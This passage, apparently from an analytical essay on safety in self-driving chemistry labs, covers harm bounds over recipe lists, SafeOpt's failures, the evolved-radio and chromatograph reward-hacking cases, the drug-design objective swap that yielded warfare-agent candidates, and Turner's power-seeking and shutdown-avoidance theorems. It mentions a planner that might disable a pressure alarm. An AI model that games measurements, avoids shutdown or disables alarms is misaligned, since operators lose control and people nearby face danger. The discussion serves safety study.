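The right-hand side does not depend on J or on the algorithm, so the reachable set, which contains every physical outcome that some allowed recipe could produce, stays the same when the objective changes. A chemist who has checked all 1,728 recipes and finds even the worst of them acceptable has covered every objective that anyone could enter, including malicious ones, and every optimizer that could replace the Gaussian process. Checking every objective instead would be impossible, because there is no limit to how many could be entered.

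The bound on harm applies to a single experiment. For a campaign of 50 experiments, the bound is 50 times as high if the harms simply add up. If one experiment can change what the next one does, for instance by leaving residue in a reactor, we can't calculate a bound for the campaign this way.

Even when the list of allowed recipes limits the possible harm, the objective still matters a lot. Suppose one recipe is far worse than all the others. A loop that runs 50 different recipes at random has a 2.9% chance of hitting it. If harm varies across the recipes about as smoothly as yield does, a loop that optimizes for harm would probably hit it in most campaigns, because the optimizer that Shields and colleagues tested found the best yield every time, usually within 50 experiments. A laboratory that relies on its list alone therefore has to accept the worst recipe on it, and a safe record under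 the old objective is poor evidence about that recipe.

Checking every recipe is practical for 1,728 recipes but not for the catalyst search's 20 million, and it is impossible when a temperature can take any value in a range, because the number of recipes is infinite. In such cases people have to approve rules instead of recipes, or assume that untested settings behave much like nearby tested ones, which makes the bound only as reliable as that assumption.

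### Settings that are safe one at a time

Laboratories usually limit each setting separately, for example with a maximum temperature and a list of approved solvents. A solvent with a low boiling point may be safe in a sealed vessel at the lowest temperature, and the highest temperature may be safe in the same vessel with a solvent that has a much higher boiling point. But heating the first solvent to the highest temperature can build up enough pressure to burst the vessel, even though both settings are allowed.

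Checking settings one at a time leaves out their combinations. The arylation table has 26 options, which form 241 pairs and 1,728 full recipes. Checking each of the 26 options separately would miss the bursting vessel. Checking the 241 pairs would catch it, but would still miss a base and a solvent that react violently with each other only at the highest temperature.

A recipe that is harmless in a small well can run away in a large reactor. In a runaway reaction, the mixture releases heat faster than the vessel loses it, so it gets hotter, reacts faster and releases still more heat. Doubling a vessel's width while keeping its shape lets it hold eight times as much mixture but gives it only four times the surface through which to lose heat. Safety depends on the equipment as well as the recipe, so a check made on well plates no longer applies once somebody scales the recipe up.

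Shields and colleagues ran all the recipes, which gave them some evidence that none of them wrecks a well plate. They learned little about toxic by-products, because they recorded yields and a glovebox would have kept any harmful vapour away from the chemists.

### Between the recipe and the robot

Errors in the software that turns a recipe into movements have also caused accidents. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated chemistry laboratory, the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia, where a robot arm puts vials into a dosing device with a glass door. The door has broken more than once because a programmer forgot the command to open it. If a programmer leaves out the command to fetch the finished vial, the next vial collides with it.

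The devices' own limits do not prevent this. A hotplate may reject a temperature above its maximum, and a robot arm may reject coordinates that would drive it into the floor, but neither limit stops one arm from swinging into another. As with the solvent and the temperature, the damage comes from combining parts that each stay within their own limits.

People caused these accidents, not an optimizer. The accidents matter for the bound because h(x) can change whenever somebody edits a script, and people edit scripts often because, as Wattoo and colleagues note, self-driving laboratories are permanently in a prototyping phase. The review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends a pilot run before any long campaign, to test failure handling and emergency procedures over representative regions of the search space. This is sensible, but a representative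 sample can easily miss the one recipe that sets the bound.

### The evolved radio

Even when every permitted action is listed, those actions can have effects that nobody listed. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the standard example. Paul Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily alternating signal, without capacitors. He built a board on which a computer could open and close switches between ten transistors. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best designs and recombines them, proposed switch patterns, and the computer loaded each one onto the physical board and measured the output. The algorithm could only choose switch positions, so its action space was as restricted as a recipe list.

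The score rewarded a steady frequency close to the target. Preliminary experiments had shown that a network of transistors almost never starts to oscillate by chance, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise, to give the search a starting point. Each measurement was 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, a window of 2 milliseconds.

Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's copper tracks acted as the aerial, connected through an open switch that was supposedly out of use. When someone held a hand near one of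 these circuits, its output voltage rose.

Nearby equipment affected other circuits too. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because current flowed to ground through it. Some of the real oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading such a circuit made it work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the same order as before.

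The reachable-set bound still holds for this board, so no objective could have led to more harm than the worst switch pattern. But nobody could have worked out the worst pattern from a diagram of ten transistors, because the diagram leaves out the copper tracks and the computers in the room. Testing every pattern on the bench would not identify it either, since the results would depend on what else was plugged in and on the order of switching. Recipes have a milder version of this problem, since a damp day, an old reagent or an impurity in one bottle of solvent can change the result.

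Bird and Layzell had also made surprises likely on purpose, by leaving out the usual engineering constraints to see what the search would use. They note that simulation would have prevented such discoveries because a simulated circuit can use only what somebody has programmed in. A chemical loop has far fewer options than their search had. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of algorithms that surprised their developers, including a group about systems that broke intended constraints. People remember and submit such stories because they are surprising, so the collection shows that these surprises occur across many kinds of machine learning but not how often.

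### Wrong readings

The radio circuits also benefited from a measurement error, because 2 milliseconds was too short to tell an oscillator from an amplifier. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses this case as an example of optimizing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy ranks one option above another when the true goal ranks them the other way. The instrument's score for a recipe list is hackable if it ranks two of the recipes in the wrong order.

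A chromatograph can easily make a yield look higher than it is. The instrument separates a mixture over time and reports each substance as a peak, but two substances that come out together form a single larger peak. Suppose recipe P gives a 70% yield, while recipe Q gives 55% plus an impurity that the software counts as another 25 percentage points. The loop then measures 80% for Q and returns it as the better recipe. *Open-Source Chromatographic Data Analysis for Reaction Optimization and Screening* warns that overlapping peaks and inaccurate integration (the step that turns a peak's area into an amount) feed wrong results to the optimizer, so its software checks each peak's purity and separates overlapping ones. This error can occur even if no agent tries to manipulate the chromatograph, because any method that favours high readings will also favour readings that are too high.

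Even random errors make the best-scoring recipe look better than it is. If 50 recipes all truly gave 70%, and the instrument erred by a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the 50 readings would be about 77% on average. Repeating the winning recipe a few times removes most of this overestimate, but not the error from an impurity that adds to the peak every time.

In the campaign described in *La Agente Óptima*, the first experiment returned a yield of zero, and the analysis was marked as passing. This could mean that no product had formed, or that the software had failed to find a clear enough peak where it expected one. The system added a result to its surrogate model only if the analysis had passed and the yield was a finite number, and a false zero meets both conditions. If nobody had questioned it, the model would have predicted low yields for similar recipes, and the loop might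 have avoided a good region for the rest of the campaign.

Some errors are harder to see because every reading is correct but some are recorded against the wrong sample. Liang and Liu (2026), in *False-science induction in autonomous scientific discovery*, tested such errors in two loops, one concerned with the fitness of a fluorescent protein and the other with the band gap of materials, an electronic property. When the wrong pairings followed a consistent pattern, the surrogate model learned a false relationship, and the loop ran its experiments on poor candidates. The same number of random swaps had a negligible effect. A summary of the data would look normal because the overall distributions of samples and measurements were unchanged. At least in these two loops, the number of errors is therefore a poor guide to the damage they do. A misnumbered rack, which shifts every label by one position,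 may well be worse than many scattered typing mistakes.

When the loop can only choose from a restricted list, a wrong reading can waste a campaign and lead to a poor recipe, but it can't make the loop choose anything outside the list. A wrong reading is more dangerous when it comes from the sensor meant to detect which settings are safe.

### An objective reversed on purpose

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an objective-swap test that a small American company ran on its own drug-design software for a conference on misuse. The software proposed new molecules, and it normally rewarded predicted usefulness and penalized predicted toxicity. The researchers changed it to reward both. In under six hours on an ordinary company server, it produced about 40,000 candidates that scored above the researchers' chosen threshold,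 including known chemical warfare agents. The researchers did not synthesize any of the candidates.

The researchers already had the model and the toxicity data, and changing the objective took very little work, which is strong evidence against relying on an objective that people can edit. But the software could propose almost any small molecule, so its possible outputs included very dangerous ones even under the normal objective, and the penalty only kept the search away from them. Reversing the objective in the arylation loop would produce a search for the worst of 1,728 ways to make one known molecule. The drug-design software also produced only a list, and somebody would still have needed materials, equipment and skill to make any of the molecules on it. A laboratory that makes whatever its software proposes removes some of that obstacle.

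A malicious user is harder to contain than a malicious objective, because someone who can change the objective can often change the list of allowed recipes too. If both are in the same settings file, the list protects against mistakes and optimizers that behave strangely, but hardly at all against that user. Storing the list in the instrument's controller, where someone else manages it, would restore much of the protection.

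### SafeOpt

Some allowed settings can still cause harm. Defences against this either exclude settings from the optimizer's choices or lower the scores of settings that look risky. If someone changes the objective, a setting can score highly enough to outweigh its penalty, but an excluded setting stays unavailable.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, excludes settings and learns along the way which ones it can allow. The user supplies a safety limit, a few settings known to be safe, and a slope bound L, the most that the safety quantity can change per unit of change in the settings. Each round then goes as follows:

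1. The Gaussian process predicts the safety quantity for every setting. SafeOpt takes the prediction minus β times its uncertainty as a lower bound, and the prediction plus β times its uncertainty as an upper bound.
2. A new setting joins the safe set if it is close enough to a safe one. The test is that the lower bound at the safe setting, minus L times the distance, still meets the limit.
3. Within the safe set, SafeOpt marks the settings that could still be the best and those whose measurement might allow the set to grow.
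4. It runs the marked setting with the widest gap between its bounds, and updates the model.

Suppose a reactor must stay below 5 bar, and the safety quantity is the headroom, 5 bar minus the pressure. At 80 °C the model predicts 2.0 bar of headroom with an uncertainty of 0.2. With β = 2, the lower bound is 1.6 bar. If the pressure can rise by at most 0.1 bar per degree, every temperature up to 96 °C is safe. If the algorithm then runs an experiment at 96 °C and the lower bound there is 0.9 bar, the safe range extends to 105 °C.

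In the original version, the safety limit applies to the same quantity that the algorithm maximizes. This suits a machine whose performance must not collapse, but a minimum yield does not limit pressure, and changing the objective also changes the limit. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which tunes the settings of real robots, measures safety separately from performance. Changing the objective then leaves the safety limits unchanged, so the method passes the objective-swap test as long as its assumptions about the safety quantity hold.

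SafeOpt also cannot leave the safe region in which it starts. If the known safe settings all use one solvent, and the way to another leads through unsafe mixtures, SafeOpt will never reach the other solvent, even if it is better. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) found such separated safe regions when tuning a robot arm. Their method monitors the robot while trying settings outside the safe set, and if trouble starts, it switches to a backup that it has already learned is safe. A chemical reactor often has no such backup, because turning off the heater does not stop a reaction that heats itself. The GoSafeOpt method also does not cover limits on a running total, such as the waste that builds up over a campaign, since a system can stay within its limits at every moment and still exceed a limit on the total.

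### Why SafeOpt's guarantee often fails

SafeOpt is proven to avoid unsafe settings with a high probability that the user chooses, but the proof requires a particular value of β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of had replaced this value with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, because the theoretical values are often too cautious for practical use. The proof does not apply to these implementations.

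To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions and ran the algorithm 10,000 times on each. Calculating β properly requires B, an upper bound on the function's norm, which roughly measures how strongly the function varies relative to the chosen kernel. The true norm was 10. They also tested one value of B that was too low and one that was too high.

| Version | Runs that broke the limit, average | Runs that broke the limit, worst function | Runs that never got started | Performance reached |
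|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B correct (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Slope and noise bounds only | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

On the worst of the paper's 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2 failed. The average failure rate was about 4%, which is still high for a method designed for cases where a single failure is unacceptable. A user with one real reactor can't know beforehand whether it resembles the worst function.

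Setting B correctly removes the failures, but a third of the runs then never get started. Setting B too high makes this worse, and setting it too low makes the algorithm unsafe. There is no known way to derive B from what engineers normally know about their equipment. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a later summary for control engineers, concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on B.

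Their alternative, in the last row of the table, calculates safety without the surrogate model, using only the slope bound L and a bound E on the measurement error. A setting is safe if the latest reading, minus E, minus L times the distance from where that reading was taken, still meets the limit. In the reactor example, a reading of 2.0 bar of headroom at 80 °C, with an error of at most 0.2 bar, means the true headroom is at least 1.8 bar. Raising the temperature by 18 degrees can use up at most 1.8 bar, so every temperature up to 98 °C is safe. If both bounds are right, this guarantee is certain. The Gaussian process still determines which safe setting to run, so a bad model can waste experiments but cannot make them unsafe.

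This again makes safety independent of the objective and the optimizer's model, which is the attraction of a recipe list, but somebody has to know the slope. Fiedler and colleagues tested artificial functions of one variable, and in the runs shown in the table they supplied a correct slope bound. Near a runaway, pressure can climb far more steeply than it did over the previous fifty degrees, so a bound taken from the calm range would fail where the laboratory needs it most. Slopes also mean little for ingredients. If the software uses plain codes, which put all ligands equally far apart, the results for one ligand let it treat either all the other ligands as safe or none of them.

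### Learning from failed experiments

Many failures in chemistry are merely annoying, such as a synthesis that gives nothing to measure. The methods in *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) are designed for such failures and treat violations as inconvenient rather than catastrophic. A second model learns from past failures how likely each untried setting is to work, which the optimizer can use in several ways.

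One method multiplies the ordinary score by the estimated probability of success, which Hickman and colleagues cap at one half so that the optimizer doesn't concentrate on settings already considered likely to work. Suppose recipes A and B, whose expected improvements were 3.07 and 2.01, have a 20% and a 95% chance of working. With B's probability capped at 50%, the weighted scores are 0.61 and 1.01, so the loop runs B. If A's expected improvement had been 6, its weighted score would have been 1.2 and the loop would have run A, despite the 80% chance of failure. This method in effect changes the objective. Another method excludes every setting whose estimated probability of success is below a threshold. If the threshold is above 20%, A is excluded however high its score is. This restricts the actions, although the restriction changes as the model learns.

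Hickman and colleagues tested these approaches on a computed data set of 1,276 possible solar-cell materials, of which 111 were stable and 7 of those also had the desired properties. They ran each approach 100 times, ending each run when it found one of the seven.

| Approach | What it changes | Candidates tested before success | Tests that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Nothing | 13.6% | 89.7% |
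| Ignore failures | Nothing | 8.9% | 86.9% |
| Record each failure as the worst result so far | The data behind the score | 4.2% | 80.4% |
| Multiply the score by the chance of success | The score | 5.0% | 85.4% |
| Exclude settings below a 50% chance | The allowed settings | 4.1% | 74.8% |

Excluding settings did best, but the uncertainty is large enough that the crude method in the third row may be just as quick. Hickman and colleagues estimate that exclusion avoids about 180 failed experiments, but their averages suggest about 60, with roughly 39 failures under exclusion (74.8% of 4.1% of 1,276) and roughly 99 when failures are ignored.

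A search with a lower failure rate can still produce more failures. In a search among 270 potential drug molecules, 19.9% of the tests failed with a strict threshold of 80%, compared with 32.8% when the optimizer ignored failures. Chemists had tried to make only 96 of the molecules, and a model supplied the results for the rest. But the strict search had to test 16.2% of the molecules to find the best one, compared with 7.6% for the search that ignored failures. By my arithmetic, that comes to about nine failures for the strict search and seven for the other. If each failure might hurt somebody, the total would matter more than the rate.

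A learned limit also cannot protect against the first accident, because the model learns where failures lie from settings that have already failed. That is acceptable when a failure means a synthesis that gives no product, but people have to write the exclusions that prevent explosions before the campaign begins.

### Rule checkers

RABIT, a tool by Wattoo and colleagues, enforces exclusions of this kind for robot commands. It tracks the state of every device, such as whether a door is open or an arm is holding a vial. Before each command, it checks the relevant rules, and if the command would break one, it halts the experiment and alerts the user. After the command, it compares the devices' actual states with the expected ones to detect malfunctions. It has 11 general rules, for example that an arm may not enter a device whose door is closed, and four specific to the Hein Lab. The developers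 drew these rules from three months of recorded commands, the laboratory's scripts and conversations with its researchers.

In the main test, a collaborator acting as a careless programmer made 16 potentially unsafe changes to scripts on a cheap copy of the laboratory, with toy devices and cardboard mock-ups. RABIT detected 8 of them. After improvements it detected 12, including all six that would have broken expensive equipment, and adding a simulator that checks the arm's path raised the total to 13. It raised no false alarms. But the developers improved RABIT after seeing which changes it had missed, so 13 out of 16 is probably too high an estimate, and they warn against treating it as the detection rate in real use.

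RABIT missed some errors. At first it let one arm hit another because the two arms used different coordinate systems. The developers fixed this by letting only one arm move at a time or by putting a virtual wall between the arms. RABIT also let a whole experiment run without a vial, since no sensor could detect whether the gripper was holding one. In another case, it let an arm smash a vial into the platform because it had calculated the arm's size without the vial. The developers have since corrected that mistake.

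People can make mistakes when setting up the rules. A researcher from the laboratory needed about three hours to describe the equipment, and the developers spent another four hours finding mistakes in the description, including a minus sign where a plus sign belonged. RABIT also doesn't account for people standing nearby. Stopping can be dangerous too, if it leaves a robot arm holding a volatile substance where someone might bump into it.

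RABIT restricts actions without checking the objective. It would block a command to heat a plate above its limit whether the loop was optimizing for yield or toxic gas. It would also let the robot carry out an allowed recipe that gives off toxic gas, because none of its 15 rules covers which substances may be mixed.

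## Does it matter that each experiment stands alone?

A rule checker such as RABIT limits what a robot may do next. The ordinary loop is also limited, without any added rule, because it scores each recipe only by the gain expected from that one experiment. This was the fourth possible explanation for why the loop never seeks a larger budget, and it combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first, about the chemistry, is that today's experiment does not change what tomorrow's can achieve. The second is that the algorithm would ignore such an effect even if there were one.

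### Bandits and decision processes

The name "bandit problem" comes from slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and pulls one lever at a time. Each pull has an immediate payout and doesn't change any of the machines. The arylation table is a bandit problem with 1,728 levers.

A Markov decision process adds states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. In chess, the position is the state, and a move that wins a pawn can lose the game because it changes the moves available later.

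An agent in such a process weighs immediate rewards against later ones using the discount factor γ, a number from zero to one. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward and is called myopic.

### A formula for power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use decision processes to make precise the idea that many different goals give an agent the same reason to gain power. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. For each goal they work out V*(s, γ), the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent starting in state s can collect. Then they average over goals:

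POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

They subtract R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches one and puts it on the scale of a single reward, so an agent that could collect 0.6 at every later step would score 0.6.

Suppose state A leads to a single final state, where the agent stays forever, and state B leads to a choice of three such final states. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From A the agent gets the reward of the one final state, which averages 1/2. From B it picks the highest of three rewards, which averages 3/4. So POWER is 1/2 at A and 3/4 at B, whatever the discount factor.

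One step earlier, the agent must choose between A and B. If γ is close to one, the rewards of A and B hardly matter, and the agent heads for the best of the four final states, which lies behind B for 3/4 of reward functions. A myopic agent compares only the rewards of A and B, so it picks B for half of reward functions, and ends up with more power in those cases only by chance. At γ = 0.5 the immediate and final rewards count equally, and by my calculation the agent picks B for 67.5% of reward functions.

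### The theorem and its conditions

In the example B wins because A's final state has a counterpart among B's three, with two left over. The main theorem of Turner and colleagues generalizes this. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes that an agent can reach from the same state, and it needs three conditions:

1. The process has finitely many states, and the agent acts optimally to maximize its average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1.
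2. The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. This means that swapping some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger.
3. The two sets share no states with any other long-run outcome that could be optimal.

Then, for most reward functions, the agent does at least as well by ending up in the larger set. "Most" here means that, across all the ways of shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the example, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. The highest reward is behind A in 6 of them and behind B in 18.

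A second result covers every discount factor, but its symmetry condition is harder to satisfy because it requires a copy of the whole route, not just the destination. The small example happens to satisfy this condition.

The theorem became well known through its application to shutdown. Modellers often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. Since an agent can usually settle in many other states, Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing average reward tend to avoid being switched off. They also conjecture, without proof, that when γ is close to one, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

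Gaining power isn't always optimal, either. In one of their examples, one state gives access to three final states, and another to only two of them. The first state has more power (3/4 versus 2/3), yet going there first is optimal for only a third of reward functions and a detour for the rest.

### Why no recipe gains power

The state of the arylation loop can be defined as the recipe that has just run. From any state, the loop can go to any of the 1,728 recipes, including the same one again. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER cannot exceed the average highest reward in the whole process, and that a state reaches this maximum if the agent can get from it to every state in one step and stay in any of them. Every recipe meets this condition, so with random rewards between 0 and 1, every state has a POWER of 1,728/1,729, or about 0.9994.

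The loop already has all the power available in this process, so no recipe can give it more. The discount factor makes no difference, because even an agent that cared about the next thousand years as much as about the next day would have no reason to run any recipe except the best one.

It does matter what the modeller put into the process, because the maximum is relative to the states in the model. A model with 1,728 recipes leaves out the bank account, the next campaign and the people in the room. If a recipe affects something that changes the later choices, the process is no longer a bandit, and the calculation has to be redone. A fixed budget of 50 experiments doesn't cause this problem, because the campaign ends then whatever the loop does. But if a result above 60% gets the loop 50 more experiments, as in the earlier example of the generous operator, some recipes lead to a state with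 more choices than others.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that theorems of this kind support the fear that AI systems will take power from humanity. He argues that a resource can be useful for an agent's goal without the agent pursuing it, and that an agent that does pursue it may stop well short of catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other things. He then raises three objections to the theorem itself.

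His first objection is that it proves the wrong thing. If an agent is already trying to disempower people, it matters that the agent avoids shutdown, because they could otherwise switch it off. But avoiding shutdown doesn't show that the agent is trying to disempower anyone. Neither does seeking POWER, which only means getting into a better position to achieve one's goals, as an agent that wants to save the whales would also do.

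Thorstad's second objection uses a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. The designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that the agent would prefer to go there under most reward functions. Adding a Dreamland with 12 states to the example above would lead the agent there under 12/16, or 75%, of reward functions, leaving 19% for B and 6% for A. Either agents would go to Dreamland, which gives designers an easy remedy, or a sophisticated agent would notice that counting one sheep is much like counting another. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but it gives up the counting argument that also supports the conclusion about shutdown.

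The third objection is to the shuffling. An agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would lead it to act differently. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the numbers on paper, but he does not think he narrowly escaped having the swapped values. He likewise expects that an intelligent agent with a reasonable capacity for moral learning, trained in reasonable surroundings, would not need luck to have decent values.

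Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some shuffles are more likely than others in practice. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), addresses a different worry, that real systems are never optimal. It extends the results to "parametrically retargetable" procedures, which a change of parameters can redirect toward other outcomes, and argues that useful training processes are often of this kind. This is an improvement, but the extended results still count parameter settings, and Thorstad can again ask why that count should be evidence of which setting a developer will end up with.

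I think the second and third objections rule out using the theorem as a forecast. The number of states depends on how finely the modeller describes the world. If the modeller splits A's one final state into four, according to which of four shelves the flask ends up on, A becomes the best choice for 4/7 of reward functions. The first objection matters less in a laboratory, where the only question is whether a loop would seek extra experiments.

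These objections don't affect the result for bandits either. In a bandit, every recipe leaves the loop with the same choices, and this holds for each reward function separately, without any counting. Thorstad's criticism leaves open whether a laboratory is a bandit.

### Information as a resource

Even if the chemistry stays constant, the data set changes after every experiment, and a result can make the next choice better. Turner and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, where they measure power relative to what the agent knows how to do. In their example, an agent that knows nothing acts at random and gets an average reward. One that has learned how to reach three of the five final states gets the best of three rewards, and one that knows the whole environment gets the best of five. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent's power rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6 as it learns,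 while the environment stays the same.

A campaign is therefore a decision process whose state is the loop's belief about the chemistry, and information is the resource to seek in it. With k experiments left and data D, the value of continuing is:

V_k(D) = the largest value, over recipes x, of the average over possible results y of [gain from y + V_{k−1}(D with the pair (x, y) added)]

where V_0 = 0. With k = 1 this is expected improvement. Rules that use a larger k are called non-myopic acquisition functions.

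Suppose the loop has two experiments left and its best yield so far is 72%. One of three untried ligands would give 90% and the other two would give 40%, but nobody knows which is the good one. The loop can also run a test reaction containing all three. That reaction will give 50%, 60% or 70%, depending on which ligand is the good one, so it can't beat the current best.

- Expected improvement scores each ligand at 18 points × 1/3 = 6 and the test at 0. The loop tries a ligand and, if it fails, tries another. Its average gain is 18 × 2/3 = 12 points.
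- A rule that looks two steps ahead runs the test, learns which ligand is good and uses it. Its gain is 18 points every time.

The test is a very small instrumental goal, since the second rule selects it only for what it makes possible. This kind of resource-seeking is harmless, and chemists do it routinely.

By the same calculation, the look-ahead rule's expected gain is 6 points with one experiment left and 18 with two, so a second experiment is worth 12 points. Suppose the list also has an option like the earlier number 1,729, which here uses up one experiment, returns a yield of 0% and grants two more. With one experiment left, a loop that uses expected improvement scores this option at zero and tries a ligand, while one that uses the look-ahead rule takes the option, because 18 is more than 6. The objective is still yield, and the recipes are the same. Replacing a one-step formula with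 a multi-step one, which an engineer would regard as a technical upgrade, has given the loop a reason to increase its budget.

Most loops remain short-sighted partly because looking ahead takes a lot of computing. If the software considers ten possible results for each of the 1,728 recipes, looking two experiments ahead means scoring about 30 million combinations, and looking three ahead means over 500 billion. Programmers can take shortcuts, such as simulating the rest of the campaign with a simple rule and averaging the outcomes. The protection that comes from short-sightedness therefore depends partly on the price of computing, which tends to fall.

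### Residue, ageing and warm-up time

In a real laboratory the equipment changes too. A reactor that has just run at 120 °C takes time to cool. Tubing carries traces of one mixture into the next, and a catalyst wears out with use.

Suppose each experiment takes an hour, and heating or cooling the reactor by 20 degrees takes another hour. The loop has to run three experiments at 80 °C and three at 120 °C. Alternating between the two temperatures takes 16 hours, 10 of them spent heating and cooling. Running the three cooler experiments first takes 8 hours in all. Expected improvement doesn't account for the time spent changing temperature, so a loop that uses it may well alternate.

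Transition-constrained Bayesian optimization treats the equipment's present settings as a state. The user specifies which settings the equipment can reach next from each state, and the algorithm looks for a whole route through the settings instead of a single best point. It runs the first step, updates the surrogate model with the result and replans the rest of the route. Planning is necessary because a step that yields little information can still be worth taking if it leads toward a promising region.

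Planning of this sort gives a loop some incentives that the ordinary loop lacks, and their strength depends on whether the change can be undone. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A dirty tube that one rinse will clean therefore hardly matters to a far-sighted planner.

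Choosing each experiment on its own matters more when experiments wear out a catalyst. If a charge of catalyst survives 40 mild experiments or 4 hot ones and can't be replaced until the next campaign, expected improvement may ruin it in an afternoon, because it will run a hot recipe whenever that scores a little higher. A planner would save the catalyst for later. Operators would welcome that, and they would also welcome a planner that avoided recipes that trip a pressure alarm and end the campaign early. This tendency to avoid shutdown is benign when the planner can only avoid the alarm by choosing milder recipes, but a planner with a command line could also switch the alarm off.

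### When a bandit is an adequate description

In their survey *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, which covers materials such as gels and polymer blends, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish laboratories by what one action consists of. In many self-driving laboratories, they write, each experiment is a single expensive query with one outcome, and a contextual bandit describes the situation well. "Contextual" means that the loop sees some circumstances before choosing, such as the materials in stock or that day's constraints. When the action is a sequence of steps, such as a synthesis in several stages, the laboratory becomes a decision process, usually one in which the agent sees only part of the state. Chen and colleagues say this distinction determines whether a myopic rule is good enough.

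Soft matter is often one of the harder cases. The same nominal mixture can turn out differently depending on mixing order, timing and room conditions, and curing or annealing can have delayed, irreversible effects. Measurements also come in sequence, with a cheap test to screen candidates and an expensive one to confirm the best. Even so, the survey describes the most common way into the field as a search over formulations alone, with one or a few numbers measured at the end. Bayesian optimization dominates these searches.

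Whether a synthesis is a bandit problem or a decision process depends partly on how people set it up, not only on the chemistry. If a chemist writes a five-stage synthesis as one long parameter vector, with every temperature and waiting time fixed in advance, the loop makes a single choice and learns the result at the end, so the problem is a bandit. If the loop may examine the mixture after stage two and decide how to go on, it is a decision process. In their survey, Chen and colleagues report that practical systems for such protocols favour structured parameterizations and conservative learning, largely because trials are scarce. This also keeps the loop closer to a bandit, but they do not present it as a safety measure or estimate how much a laboratory loses by using the simpler description.

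By this standard, the direct arylation is about as close to a bandit as a chemistry experiment can be. Each recipe had its own well and fresh reagents, and in the replayed campaigns each experiment was a table lookup, which leaves the table unchanged. A robot that rinses and reuses the same reactors is a little further from a bandit, and a flow reactor with an ageing catalyst is further still.

### A short-sighted learner and a long-sighted selector

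Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that an algorithm can still work toward later rewards when its discount factor is set to zero. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it receives later. In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the score, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. For the ordinary loop, the operator's offer of 50 extra experiments is a hidden incentive.

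Two tiny tests make the hidden incentive easy to see. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. Predicting more than 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

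| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round, so cooperation is worthwhile for any agent with a discount factor above 1/2. The agents in the test had a discount factor of zero, so they should defect, and an agent that mostly cooperates fails.

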